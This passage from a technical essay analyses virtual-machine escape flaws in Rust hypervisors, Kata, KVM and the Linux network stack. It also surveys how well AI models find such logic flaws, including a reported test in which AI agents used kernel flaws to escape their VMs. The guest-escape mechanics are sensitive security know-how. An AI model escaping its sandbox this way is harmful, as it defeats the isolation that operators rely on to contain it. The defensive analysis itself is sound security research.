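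Reviewers can find where memory errors can do damage more easily in a Rust monitor than in one written in C, because they can start by searching for the word `unsafe`. But the mistake that leads to the damage is often somewhere else in the code. The mistake in Firecracker was accepting a setting at the wrong stage, and in Cloud Hypervisor it was confusing two requests, neither of which has to involve a pointer.

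Attackers can do the same search in open-source code, and a smaller area to examine helps whichever side examines it more thoroughly. Cloud Hypervisor's flaw survived for about 30 major versions even though buffers shared with the kernel are a well-known danger. Developers can now use AI models for this search too, as Anthropic's report to Amazon shows, but they have to find and fix the flaws before an attacker uses them.

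Rust did not make the remaining flaws less harmful, because once unsafe code writes to the wrong memory, an attacker has much the same opportunity as in a C monitor. Firecracker's users had other protections, such as the jailer and having PCI off by default, but a C monitor could have had these too.

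## Logic and design flaws in Rust monitors

In February 2026, Cloud Hypervisor's developers disclosed a flaw that let a guest read files on the host. It had a higher severity score than either the Firecracker or the Cloud Hypervisor memory error, although it corrupted no memory. The code obeyed all of Rust's rules, so the compiler accepted it.

Documented cases in Rust monitors and the programs around them involve five kinds of mistake:

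| Mistake | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The monitor trusts data that the guest can rewrite | CVE-2026-27211, in Cloud Hypervisor |
| A privileged helper uses a file path that somebody else can redirect | CVE-2026-1386, in Firecracker's jailer |
| A configuration gives users more power than the operator intended | CVE-2026-44210, in Kata Containers |
| Guests share state that should be private, or can change state that should be fixed | CVE-2026-24834, in Kata Containers with Cloud Hypervisor |
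| The monitor mishandles an impossible value or fails to enforce a limit | Several fixes in Cloud Hypervisor 52.0 |

### A disk that changed its own format

A raw disk image is a plain copy of a disk's sectors, with nothing to identify its format. A QCOW2 image begins with a header, which can name a second file, called a backing file, to read data from. If the operator didn't specify a format, Cloud Hypervisor guessed it from the image's contents.

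A raw image begins with sector 0 of the guest's disk, which the guest can normally write to. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-27211* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, a guest could put a QCOW2 header there that pointed to a file on the host. The next time Cloud Hypervisor scanned the disk, it treated the image as QCOW2 and served that file's contents to the guest. A guest could trigger a scan by rebooting, so the attacker needed no help from the operator. The flaw affected versions 34.0 to 50.0.

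Every step was memory-safe:

1. The guest writes to sector 0, and the monitor copies the bytes to the disk file without interpreting them.
2. At the next scan, the monitor reads the header into a buffer that is large enough for it.
3. It extracts a valid file name from the header.
4. It asks the host kernel to open the file, and the kernel agrees because the process has permission.
5. It copies the file's contents into a buffer that lies entirely within guest memory.

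The mistake is that the monitor treats the bytes as customer data in step 1 but as instructions in step 2. A monitor can safely leave the contents of a disk write unchecked only if it never interprets them later.

Cloud Hypervisor's v50.1 release notes list three changes: backing files are off by default, operators can state the image type explicitly, and a guest can't write to sector 0 of an image that the monitor has guessed to be raw. Sector 0 usually holds the partition table, so the last change also stops a guest on such a disk from changing its partitions. Stating the type is a cleaner solution because it avoids this restriction. Cloud Hypervisor 52.0 deprecated automatic detection and extended the ban on sector-0 writes to VHD, another disk format, which suggests that the first repair was too narrow.

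QEMU's developers had dealt with this danger years earlier, and QEMU also restricts writes to the first sector when it has guessed that an image is raw. A rewrite in a safer language can leave out such protections. The Rust consultancy corrode found the same problem in the Rust versions of the Unix tools, where a surprising number of the 44 CVEs arose because the tools behaved differently from the GNU originals.

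The surest remedy would have been a narrower feature set. Firecracker doesn't interpret disk formats, so it couldn't have had this flaw. Stronger types could also have helped:

```rust
pub struct OperatorPath(PathBuf);   // only the configuration module can make one

pub fn open_backing_file(path: &OperatorPath) -> io::Result<File> {
    File::open(&path.0)
}
```

A file name from a disk header is not an `OperatorPath`, so the compiler would reject code that passes it to this function. But a programmer must first notice that the two kinds of path need different types, and noticing this is most of the effort of preventing the flaw.

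Confinement would have limited the damage, because the guest could obtain only files that the monitor process could open. The advisory recommends Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process restrict its own access to files. A seccomp system-call filter would probably not have helped, because the monitor has to open files and seccomp can't inspect their names.

### Privileged helpers and file paths

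In January 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) bulletin disclosed a flaw in Firecracker's jailer. The jailer copies the Firecracker program into a restricted directory while the jailer still has root privileges. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), another user on the host who could write to that directory beforehand might use a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another path) to make the jailer overwrite a file elsewhere.

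The attacker needs an account on the host and write access to the jailer's directory, so code in a guest can't use the flaw to escape. Amazon's own services were not vulnerable because they restrict access to the directory, and AWS advised operators who couldn't upgrade to do the same.

Rust's standard library makes this kind of mistake easy. The consultancy corrode explains that a path is only a name to the kernel, and that convenient functions such as `File::create` look it up again on each call. It considers such races in some ways easier to avoid in C, where programmers more naturally open a directory once and work relative to that handle. Rust can do this too, and it has a `create_new` option that fails if anything already exists at the path. A jailer whose internal functions accepted open directory handles instead of bare paths would make the mistake much harder to repeat.

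Automatic tools do little to catch logic and design flaws. The compiler and the standard linter and dependency checker caught none of the 44 flaws in the Unix tools. The auditors found 113 issues in total (Funk, 2026, *uutils coreutils CVEs*).

A guest can sometimes reach a helper process directly. Kata Containers runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines and offers a choice of monitors, including Cloud Hypervisor. It can share a host directory with the guest through virtiofsd, a separate process on the host. Bombo (2026) reported in *CVE-2026-47243* that one configuration of Kata 3.30 ran virtiofsd as root with neither its sandbox nor its system-call filter. An attacker with root rights in the guest could make virtiofsd create links in sensitive places on the host, outside the shared directory.

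This is much more serious than the jailer flaw because the attack starts in the guest. Moving a device into its own process, as crosvm does, improves isolation only if that process has few privileges, and this one had root privileges. The remedy was to confine the process, an option virtiofsd already offered but Kata had turned off.

### Configuration that grants too much

Someone who creates a pod (a group of containers that run together) can attach annotations, short settings that Kata reads. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-44210* (2026), Kata's default configuration before version 3.31.0 let pod creators use annotations to pass arbitrary command-line options to virtiofsd. Certain options would make virtiofsd share the host's entire file system, so the guest could read or write any file on it.

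The monitor worked correctly, and virtiofsd behaved as its options specified. The flaw was in who Kata allowed to set those options, so even a perfect monitor, in any language, would not have prevented it.

Code inside a guest normally can't edit its own pod's annotations, so an AI agent confined there couldn't use this flaw unless it had permission to create pods. Some agents start their own sandboxes, and in those cases the configuration interface is part of the attack surface.

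Kata had a similar problem with another annotation. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-50540*, versions before 4.0.0 let it point to any configuration file on the host. A user who could place a file on the host could then choose which program Kata ran as root for the monitor or file-sharing process.

A narrower interface would have prevented both. Kata could replace the free-form string of options with a structured type that has fields for harmless settings, such as cache size, but no field for the shared directory. Confinement is less reliable here because the user's options could also disable virtiofsd's sandbox, so the limits would have to come from something the user can't configure.

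### State that guests share or can change

CVE-2026-24834 affected Kata with Cloud Hypervisor. Kata supplied the guest's system image as persistent memory, a device the guest can access like RAM. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-24834* explains that the Linux driver in the guest never marked this region as read-only. A container user could therefore modify the guest's file system and eventually run code as root in the virtual machine. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24834* (2026) lists Kata 3.27.0 as the first fixed version.

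Kata's developers believed that the host and other virtual machines were safe, so this was not an escape. But it shows that "requires administrator rights in the guest" is a weak precondition, because an attacker may find a way to get them. According to the advisory, QEMU on ARM processors couldn't make such memory read-only, so a guest's write might reach the image file. The dependable remedy is for the host to enforce the read-only restriction, because the attacker may control the guest's kernel.

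Snapshots can break isolation even if no guest writes anything. A service can start virtual machines quickly by saving the memory of a running one and restoring several copies. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) points out that this also copies values that programs expect to be unique, such as request identifiers and nonces, which are numbers that an encryption program must use only once.

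Suppose a program is about to encrypt a message when the service takes the snapshot. Many ciphers derive a stream of bits, s, from a key and a nonce, then combine it with the message by exclusive or (⊕). Two restored copies would use the same s for different messages m₁ and m₂:

c₁ = m₁ ⊕ s and c₂ = m₂ ⊕ s, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

Anybody who sees both encrypted messages and knows one original can calculate the other. If the copies belong to different customers, one customer could read s from its own memory. Rust's ownership rules can stop a program from using a one-time value twice, but they don't control a snapshot, which duplicates the whole memory, so each copy of the program can use the value once.

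*Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) warns that the copies may also have the same memory layout. Programs randomise their layout so that an attacker can't predict where code and data are, but a customer with one copy could learn the layout of the others. The paper suggests regenerating snapshots periodically or rearranging guest memory at each restore. Hardware random numbers can reseed the guest kernel's random number generator, but libraries in ordinary programs may keep their old state. The simplest precaution is never to restore different customers' virtual machines from the same snapshot.

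### Impossible values and missing limits

The release notes for Cloud Hypervisor 52.0 describe several ways a guest could make the monitor panic, including an out-of-range queue number and malformed addresses sent to the virtual IOMMU. In Rust, these bugs caused crashes instead of what might have been memory corruption, and the monitor now handles many of them as ordinary errors.

The memory balloon, through which the host reclaims memory from a guest, needed three corrections. One fixed a calculation in which the monitor used the guest's reported balloon size without checking it. If a guest with 1,024 mebibytes of memory reported a balloon of 1,025, a plain 64-bit subtraction would wrap round and result in about 16 exbibytes of remaining memory. The corrected calculation stops at zero. The other two corrections keep the balloon's reported range within its region and compare a requested size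 with the guest's total RAM.

Version 52.0 also rejects a rate limit on a vhost-user device, presumably because a separate process does that device's work and the monitor can't slow it down. An operator who had set such a limit might have wrongly believed that it kept one guest from crowding out its neighbours.

Types that can only hold validated sizes would help prevent impossible values. Control groups are better for resource limits, because the kernel enforces them on the whole process even if the monitor's own accounting is wrong.

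### What a proof would have had to state

A proof of memory safety would have ruled out none of these flaws except perhaps some of the panics. Even a proof that Cloud Hypervisor followed the QCOW2 format exactly could have succeeded, because the format permits backing files. The specification would have needed properties like these:

| Flaw | Property to prove |
| --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-27211 | A guest's disk reads return data only from files that the operator assigned to that disk |
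| CVE-2026-1386 | The jailer writes only inside its new directory, whatever other users do there |
| CVE-2026-47243 | No guest request changes anything outside the shared directory |
| CVE-2026-44210 | No setting under a pod creator's control adds to the host files that the guest can reach |
| CVE-2026-24834 | No program in a container can change the guest's system image |
| Snapshot copies | Two restored machines have only a negligible chance of using the same secret random value |
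| Balloon and queue errors | The monitor keeps running within its limits, whatever values the guest sends |

Each property is short, but some would be hard to prove. Proving the jailer's property requires a model of the host's file system and of other processes acting at the same time. The pod creator's property concerns Kata, so a proof about the monitor alone would not cover it.

Once somebody has stated a property, software can search for violations. *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning* (2026) describes LL-Verifier, which checks a model of a system against rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must be true as the system runs. If A(g) is the set of files assigned to guest g, the disk rule would be:

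always (g reads file f → f ∈ A(g))

LL-Verifier found 35 logic flaws in 27 devices, 30 of them previously unknown. Model checking is less conclusive than a proof about the program itself, because the model may differ from the code.

Developers can also test for one particular effect. For example, they could put a file with a unique marker on a test host and fail the test if the marker appeared in a guest. A flaw that let the guest read the host's files would then produce a signal as clear as a crash. No equivalent test covers logic flaws in general, because a tool can't recognise a forbidden result until somebody has defined it.

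### Severity and preconditions

| Flaw | Attacker's starting point | Main condition | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-27211 (logic) | Guest | A writable raw disk with automatic detection | 9.1 |
| CVE-2026-1386 (logic) | User account on the host | Write access to the jailer's directory | 6.0 |
| CVE-2026-44210 (logic) | Permission to create pods | Default configuration | 5.8 |
| CVE-2026-5747 (memory) | Administrator in the guest | PCI turned on, and more to run code | 8.7 |
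| CVE-2026-45782 (memory) | Guest | Asynchronous disk access | 8.9 |

All scores in the table use version 4.0 of the standard severity scale. On version 3.1, the US vulnerability database gives Cloud Hypervisor's disk flaw the maximum of 10.0. That seems too high, because it includes a high rating for damage to data integrity, while the advisory describes only reading data. Without integrity damage, the same formula gives 8.6. The Kata configuration flaw scores 9.9 on version 3.1 and 5.8 on version 4.0, where the scorer recorded harm only to other systems and none to Kata itself. Since one flaw's score can differ by four points between versions, the scores aren't a reliable way to judge whether logic flaws are worse than memory errors.

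The disk flaw needed only a writable disk, which most guests have, and a host that left the disk format to automatic detection. Firecracker's memory flaw needed an optional feature, plus further conditions before an attacker could run code. But a successful memory attack may give control of the whole monitor, while the disk flaw exposed only files that the monitor process could read. Those files could still include passwords or another customer's disk image if the operator had confined the monitor badly.

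A logic flaw also takes less work to exploit. An attacker who finds a memory error still has to turn it into a working exploit, which Anthropic's model failed to do with the one it found in an unnamed monitor. A logic flaw often gives the attacker the result they want directly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 30% chance of finding a particular memory error and a 20% chance of then exploiting it, for a total of 6%. A logic flaw with a 10% chance of being found and a 90% chance of working would be more dangerous, at 9%, even though it is harder to find.

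### Whether AI attackers are better or worse at finding them

The main difficulty for an AI attacker is confirming that a flaw it reports is real. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors partly because an error detector can separate real ones from false reports almost perfectly. An earlier Claude model had reported 112 bugs in Firefox, all of them real. They had no such check for logic flaws. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) cites the same problem to explain why fuzzers, automated testing tools that watch for crashes, are likely to miss logic bugs.

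*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 132 real logic flaws in applications, after removing names and other clues that might let a model recall a published flaw. Each flaw needed its own specification and a detector for the forbidden effect. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23% of attempts, and six systems together found 63 of the 132 flaws. Restoring the names for a group of 20 flaws raised the success rate from 21% to 41%, so some of the success in other tests probably comes from recalling published flaws.

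Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5, far less than a serious attacker would spend. But larger budgets on difficult flaws produced only 8 successes in 160 attempts. Those 160 include 20 attempts by GPT-6 Astra that never produced a result, apparently because safeguards blocked them, so the test provides little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Only two of the flaws tested were in Rust software.

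False reports are another problem. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 35 C and C++ projects, each with a known logic flaw. One flaw was in libvirt, a program for managing virtual machines. Every line of the faulty function was correct, but the function lacked a check that similar functions had, so a client with read-only access could change a setting. The paper's system gave the model a summary of each project's users, protected data and trust boundaries, and found 20 of the 35 flaws. It also produced an average of 342 other reports in one project, though some may have been real flaws that nobody had confirmed. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that when models correctly called code vulnerable, 30% of the verdicts rested on wrong reasoning.

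False reports hurt developers more than attackers, because a developer has to review every report, while an attacker can try them out on a private copy of an open-source monitor and needs only one that works. An attacker can set up the marker-file test as easily as a developer can.

There is also good evidence that models are becoming strong at this work. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could reliably distinguish what code was meant to do from what it did, and found several complete bypasses of login systems. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and it missed only four that the older model had found. The largest gains were on integer overflows and logic errors. Reviewing a single change is easier than searching a whole monitor, but developers need that kind of review when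 they add features.

*PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that coding agents find with those that maintainers fix. Agents were more likely to find logical bugs that cause subtly incorrect behaviour. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the bugs agents found but 9.9% of those maintainers fixed. At the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs that agents reported would remain unfixed for at least ten years. If the same is true of monitors, defenders will need to repair logic flaws much faster to benefit from finding them.

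AI attackers are probably still worse at finding logic flaws than memory errors, but their advantage over older tools is greater for logic flaws because fuzzers were poor at finding them. Skill at finding logic flaws could also expose more memory errors in Rust monitors. *Agentic Fuzzing* cites V8's developers, who report that vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, usually begin as logic bugs and become memory corruption only when exploited. Firecracker's late queue change and Cloud Hypervisor's duplicate request numbers followed a similar pattern.

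## Flaws in the host kernel and the processor

A guest can attack the host kernel directly, even if its monitor has no flaws. In 2026, researchers disclosed at least six Linux flaws, most of them in KVM, that let a guest corrupt or read the host kernel's memory. Writing the monitor in Rust has no effect on such flaws. Confining the monitor process also has little effect, because the attacker doesn't need to take it over.

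### How guest input reaches the host kernel

Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, nearly all of it in C. A single server uses only part of that, since drivers make up about 70% of the code, according to *Asterinas*, and most of them are for hardware the server doesn't have. The rest is still many times larger than a Rust monitor, and a guest's data passes through a good deal of it. When a program in the guest sends a network packet, it typically travels like this:

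1. The guest's kernel puts the packet in a virtio queue, along with a short header of instructions, such as where in the packet a checksum still has to go.
2. The monitor checks the addresses and lengths and locates the packet in guest memory.
3. The monitor passes the packet and its instructions to a tap device, which is a virtual network card in the host kernel.
4. The host kernel reads the packet's internet address, applies firewall rules and decides where to send it. It may also fill in the checksum or split the packet into smaller pieces.
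5. The driver for the physical network card sends the packet.

The monitor's code runs only in steps 2 and 3, so Rust can help only there. The monitor only moves the packet's contents, but the host kernel interprets them, so bytes that can't harm the monitor may still harm the kernel. Disk requests also pass through the host's file system and storage drivers, and KVM handles many of the guest's memory faults and interrupts without involving the monitor.

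Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift measured this dependence in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (2020). They recorded which host kernel code ran under Firecracker and under gVisor, a Google sandbox that handles many system calls in its own process. Both ran substantially more kernel code than ordinary Linux programs, even though both are designed to move work out of the host kernel. The study is old, and the amount of code that runs is a poor measure of exposure, because an ordinary program can make any system call with any arguments, while a guest can only influence the calls its monitor makes. But the result shows that a small monitor doesn't imply a small trusted computing base.

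Attackers may concentrate on this layer because, as Wilhelm points out, a flaw in KVM can work against any monitor that uses it, including the private ones that cloud companies don't publish. When he wrote, almost every large cloud provider apart from Microsoft's Azure used KVM. As Rust removes flaws from monitors, KVM flaws become relatively more valuable.

The kernel also limits how much a better monitor can reduce the risk of escape. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 20% chance of escaping through the monitor and an independent 20% chance of escaping through the kernel. The total chance of escape is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. If a Rust monitor cuts the first chance to 2%, the total falls to 1 − 0.98 × 0.8, or about 22%, and even a perfect monitor would only lower it to 20%.

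### Nested virtualization and KVM's shadow tables

Most of the recent KVM flaws require nested virtualization, a feature that lets a guest run its own virtual machines. Customers use it, for example, to test cloud software or to run Firecracker on a rented virtual machine. KVM enables it by default on Intel and AMD processors.

Nesting makes memory management much harder. When an ordinary guest accesses memory, the processor does two translations. It uses the guest's tables to turn a program's address into an address in guest memory, then KVM's tables to turn that into an address in host memory. A guest inside a guest needs a third translation, but the processor can do only two, so KVM combines two of the tables into one, called a shadow table.

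Suppose the outer guest keeps page 5 of the inner guest's memory in its own page 20, and KVM keeps that in page 900 of the host. The shadow table then needs an entry that maps 5 to 900. If the outer guest moves the inner page to its page 21, KVM has to find and remove the old entry. It also has to free unused shadow tables without freeing any still in use. The outer guest decides when these changes happen and can make several at once from different virtual processors.

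| Flaw | Component | Age when found | What the attacker needs | Kind of fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2021-29657 | KVM's nested virtualization on AMD | About 5 months | A guest with nested virtualization | KVM checks a value that the guest can still change |
| Januscape, CVE-2026-53359 | KVM's shadow tables on Intel and AMD | About 16 years | Root in the guest, nested virtualization | Use-after-free |
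| ITScape, CVE-2026-46316 | KVM's interrupt controller on Arm | About 2 years | Control of the guest's kernel | Race leading to use-after-free |
| Zapscape, CVE-2026-64561 | KVM's shadow tables on Intel and AMD | Almost 6 years | Control of the guest's kernel, nested virtualization | Use-after-free |
| PwnEscape, CVE-2026-99999 | The host's IPv4 networking | 16 to 18 years | Control of a guest with a network card | Missing validation |

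Wilhelm found the 2021 flaw. As far as he knew, his was the first public account of an escape through KVM that didn't rely on a flaw in the monitor. The flaw had become exploitable so recently that he thought most real deployments were safe, and he presented it mainly to show that attacks on a hypervisor are more than theoretical.

The security researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed three flaws, ITScape, Januscape and Zapscape, between June and August 2026. In Januscape, KVM looked for an existing shadow table to reuse and compared only its address, although two tables with the same address can have different purposes (The Hacker News, 2026). The faulty code dated from August 2010. The public demonstration crashes the host, which stops every virtual machine on it. Kim says a second, unreleased exploit runs code on the host as root.

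Kim submitted that exploit to kvmCTF, Google's reward program for KVM flaws, which pays up to $250,000 for a full escape. The fix added one comparison. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* advisory recommends disabling nested virtualization as an alternative to patching, and UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known attacks that used the flaw.

Zapscape is an ordering bug in KVM. KVM checked that a shadow table was still valid, then freed some memory, which could invalidate the table, and then kept using the table. The fix moves the check to after the memory is freed. According to The Hacker News (2026), Kim's demonstration runs commands on the host, but he warned that it would need adapting to work in a real cloud.

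The same part of KVM had at least one more use-after-free that year. Openwall's *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free* (2026) describes a flaw that two Amazon engineers found by fuzzing in March, and KVM's developers fixed a related flaw in May. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that in November researchers read 127 gigabytes of a DigitalOcean server's memory from a guest. That flaw also required nested virtualization, on an AMD processor.

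The ITScape flaw shows that turning off nested virtualization isn't enough. It is in the code for an Arm interrupt controller, one of the few devices that KVM emulates in the kernel. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-46316* (2026), several operations could clear the same cache at once, and each could drop the cache's single reference to an entry, so the kernel might free an entry that was still in use. The kernel's team rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10. Red Hat rated it 7.0, partly because its scorer didn't record any effect beyond the vulnerable system, which is odd for a flaw that lets a guest escape to the host.

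Januscape's age also bears on the half-life argument for leaving old C code in place. If flaws had the average lifetime of 2.5 years that Google measured in Android and Chromium, only about one in 600 would survive for 16 years (e^(−16/2.5) ≈ 0.0017). A very large kernel could still contain a few such flaws, but the discovery of several old ones in one small part of KVM within months suggests that flaws last longer than this estimate predicts in code that few people had searched closely.

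Fixes also take time to reach servers. Linux's developers merged the Januscape fix into the public source code on 19 June but did not release corrected stable versions until 4 July. The Zapscape fix became public on 21 July, and Debian still listed its stable kernels as vulnerable on 6 August. In both cases, anyone who understood the change had about two weeks to attack machines that had no packaged fix, and AI models that read code well make this delay more dangerous.

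### PwnEscape and the host's network code

PwnEscape concerns the checksum instructions in the packet example. It is not in KVM and needs no nested virtualization. According to AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026), a guest can leave a packet's checksum for the host to calculate and tell it where to write the result. The host kernel didn't check that position against the packet's IPv4 header, so it could overwrite a header it had already read and then misjudge the header's length. The flaw comes from two features added to Linux in 2008 and 2010.

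Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found the flaw during Vercel's public bounty challenge. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that each packet could carry back about 32 bytes of host memory, and the guest could repeat the leak by sending more packets. Yibelo demonstrated this on Vercel's live sandboxes, which are Firecracker microVMs on Amazon servers, and Vercel confirmed it. Vercel said nobody in the challenge had shown that they could read a customer's files, secrets or application data. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that in November 2026 pwn.ai demonstrated, in its own set-up, running code on the host from a Firecracker guest.

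This is the most damaging case for anyone who relies on a Rust monitor alone. Firecracker worked as designed, and pwn.ai found no misconfiguration in Vercel's sandbox, which it considered better hardened than the industry norm. The jailer and the system-call filter didn't prevent the leak because the monitor has to be allowed to send packets.

Yibelo's research used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its main reasoning engine, though people directed the work and confirmed the results on their own machines. This one success shows that a model can help find a flaw that people had missed for well over a decade, but it doesn't show how often a model would find one. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that AI agents also used kernel flaws to escape in a test by the security company Trail of Bits.

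Michael Tsirkin of Red Hat wrote a partial fix, a check that stops checksum positions from pointing into the IPv4 header. The kernel now applies it in five places. He called the change "a defence in depth measure", since it doesn't validate every packet entering the kernel.

### Which flaws a Rust kernel or a narrower monitor would have prevented

| Flaw | If the kernel code had been safe Rust | If the monitor had exposed less |
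| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2021-29657 | Probably still a flaw | Prevented by hiding nested virtualization |
| Januscape | Use-after-free probably prevented, wrong table still possible | Prevented by hiding nested virtualization |
| ITScape | Prevented | Prevented if the guest could do without this controller |
| Zapscape | Use-after-free probably prevented, wrong order still possible | Prevented by hiding nested virtualization |
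| PwnEscape | Missing check still possible, leak probably prevented | Probably prevented by refusing checksum requests |

ITScape is the clearest success for Rust. The C code gave up the cache's claim on whatever entry it was looking at, even if another processor had just removed that entry. In Rust, removing an entry from a collection transfers ownership of it:

```rust
if let Some(entry) = cache.remove(&id) {
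    drop(entry);   // only the caller that removed the entry gets here
}
```

A second caller receives `None` and has nothing to release. The official fix makes the C code behave the same way, but a C programmer has to remember the rule, whereas Rust's compiler enforces it. The compiler would also have required some form of lock before letting several processors change the cache.

Rust's ownership rules, by contrast, would not have prevented the 2021 flaw, because they do not apply to a guest that changes its own memory between a check and a later use. The remedy, as with a monitor's queues, is to copy the value once, which works just as well in C.

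Rust would only partly protect the shadow tables. Safe Rust could keep a table in memory until every reference to it was gone, which would prevent the kernel from writing to freed memory. But the processor also reads these tables, and the compiler can't track that use, just as it can't track the kernel's use of a monitor's disk buffer, so some of the code would have to be unsafe.

A logic flaw is also worse in the host kernel than in a monitor. When Rust turns a monitor's use-after-free into a mix-up between two disk requests, an attacker can usually do much less with it. But if Rust turned a use-after-free in KVM into an outdated page-table entry, the guest might still be able to access a page that has since been reassigned, and so escape even though every access in the kernel's own code was valid.

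In PwnEscape, the misplaced checksum stays inside the packet, so a bounds check wouldn't catch it, though it probably would catch the later access that relied on the wrong length. The kernel might then panic, which can stop the whole host. Kernel programmers who use Rust therefore need to be even more careful than monitor programmers to handle bad lengths as ordinary errors.

Exposing less to guests would have worked at least as well as Rust in these cases, and much sooner. An operator can disable nested virtualization with one setting, or the monitor can hide it from individual guests. The affected part of the Arm interrupt controller mainly serves PCI devices, so a monitor that offers only simpler devices can leave it out. To avoid PwnEscape, a monitor would have had to tell guests to calculate their own checksums and clear any instructions that a hostile guest sent anyway. This would have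 slowed the network somewhat, and before October 2026 nobody had much reason to do it.

Developers could reasonably have treated nested virtualization as dangerous by 2021. Wilhelm chose to study it because its code is complex, and he had already found flaws in it on Intel before he looked at AMD. Checksum requests, by contrast, looked harmless, and most customers would find network access much harder to give up than nested virtualization. The record of known flaws is biased towards nested virtualization because researchers look where they have succeeded before. Turning it off removes a known concentration of flaws, but the rest of KVM may also have some.

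Some companies can't turn off nested virtualization because they run Firecracker inside rented virtual machines. Januscape and Zapscape require control of the outer virtual machine's kernel, so code in the inner microVM would first have to escape into the outer virtual machine. A company that rents a whole physical server, as Vercel does, doesn't need nested virtualization.

### Drivers in Linux and a separate Rust kernel

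Linux officially accepted Rust in 2022, mainly for "leaf" modules, such as drivers, that other parts of the kernel don't depend on. *Asterinas* cites a study that found 19,000 lines of Rust in the kernel and another 112,000 waiting to be added. Linux's maintainers ended Rust's experimental status in December 2025, so the kernel contains more Rust now, but Rust is still a small part of it.

This work will do little for guest isolation in the near term. Drivers make up most of Linux, and Rust should make new ones safer, but none of the five flaws in the table was in a driver for physical hardware. Rust would affect flaws like these only if developers used it to rewrite KVM's memory management or the core network code, and both are old, performance-critical and closely tied to the surrounding C code.

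A Rust module in Linux also has to call C constantly. Of 11 Rust components that *Asterinas* examined, including the shared support library, 6 used unsafe code. Some conflicts between the two languages have no easy solution. For example, Rust lets a program forget a value without cleaning it up, but forgetting the guard for a held kernel lock can cause a use-after-free.

The first CVE for Rust code in Linux, CVE-2025-68260, was a race in unsafe code that managed a linked list in the Rust version of Android's Binder driver. It could corrupt the list and crash the kernel. The kernel's developers published well over a hundred CVEs for C code on the same day, but the counts can't be compared fairly because Linux has far more C than Rust. The flaw fits the pattern in Rust monitors, where memory errors are rare and occur around unsafe code.

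*Asterinas* proposes a new kernel, written in Rust. The kernel, developed by Ant Group and several Chinese universities, runs Linux programs but shares no code with Linux. Only a small core may use unsafe Rust, and it controls everything that could break memory safety, including the kernel's own memory, its page tables and the unit that restricts devices' access to memory. Everything else, including file systems, network code and most drivers, must be written in safe Rust and work through the core's functions.

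Both parts run in the processor's privileged mode and share an address space, so a call between them takes no longer than an ordinary function call. The separation depends on the compiler instead of the hardware. If the core is sound, a mistake in the network code can crash the kernel or send the wrong data but can't corrupt memory.

| Rust kernel | Share of code trusted for memory safety |
| --- | --- |
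| Asterinas | 14.0% |
| Tock | 43.8% |
| Theseus | 62.4% |
| RedLeaf | 66.1% |

Asterinas has over 100,000 lines of Rust, and its trusted core is 14% of that, or roughly 14,000 lines. That is small enough for experts to review in full, and close to the size of kernels that people have formally verified. Its developers also adapted Miri to look for faults in the core. The 14% doesn't include the compiler, Rust's core library, the firmware or the processor, and it counts only the code trusted for memory safety, so a logic flaw can also be anywhere in the other 86%.

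Speed doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle. On small tests dominated by system calls, Asterinas scored 1.08 relative to Linux, where higher is better. It scored 1.17 with the web server Nginx and 1.31 with the database Redis, but only 0.85 with the database SQLite. Asterinas is young and supports fewer features than Linux, so it may lose some of this advantage as it grows.

The bigger difficulty is that Asterinas is incomplete. It supports over 210 of Linux's system calls, far more than the 55 that Firecracker's filter allowed, but Firecracker also needs KVM. Somebody would have to write a Rust replacement for KVM that manages guests' page tables, and every server would need drivers for its hardware.

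If developers built such a hypervisor on the same principle, shadow-table mistakes would be less dangerous because the core could refuse to map any page that the kernel's safety depends on. Faulty code outside the core might expose one guest's page to another, which is still an escape, but it couldn't let a guest read or overwrite the kernel's data. This would improve on KVM, where one such mistake can give an attacker control of the whole host. Building it would take years, so for now an operator gains more by patching Linux quickly and exposing less of it.

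### Leaks through the processor

Guests on the same server also share its processor, and some processors leak data between programs even when all the software is correct. The best-known attacks of this kind, called Spectre, exploit the way a processor guesses what a program will do next.

Rust's bounds checks don't prevent this. In the earlier example, the guest supplied an index of 300 for a table of 256 entries. Suppose the program reads the entry instead of writing to it. If the check has passed many times before, the processor may predict that it will pass again and read position 300 before the comparison finishes. When the comparison fails, the processor discards the result and the program panics. The program remains memory-safe by Rust's definition, but the read can leave a trace in the cache, the processor's store of recently used data, and an attacker can sometimes recover the data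 by timing later memory accesses.

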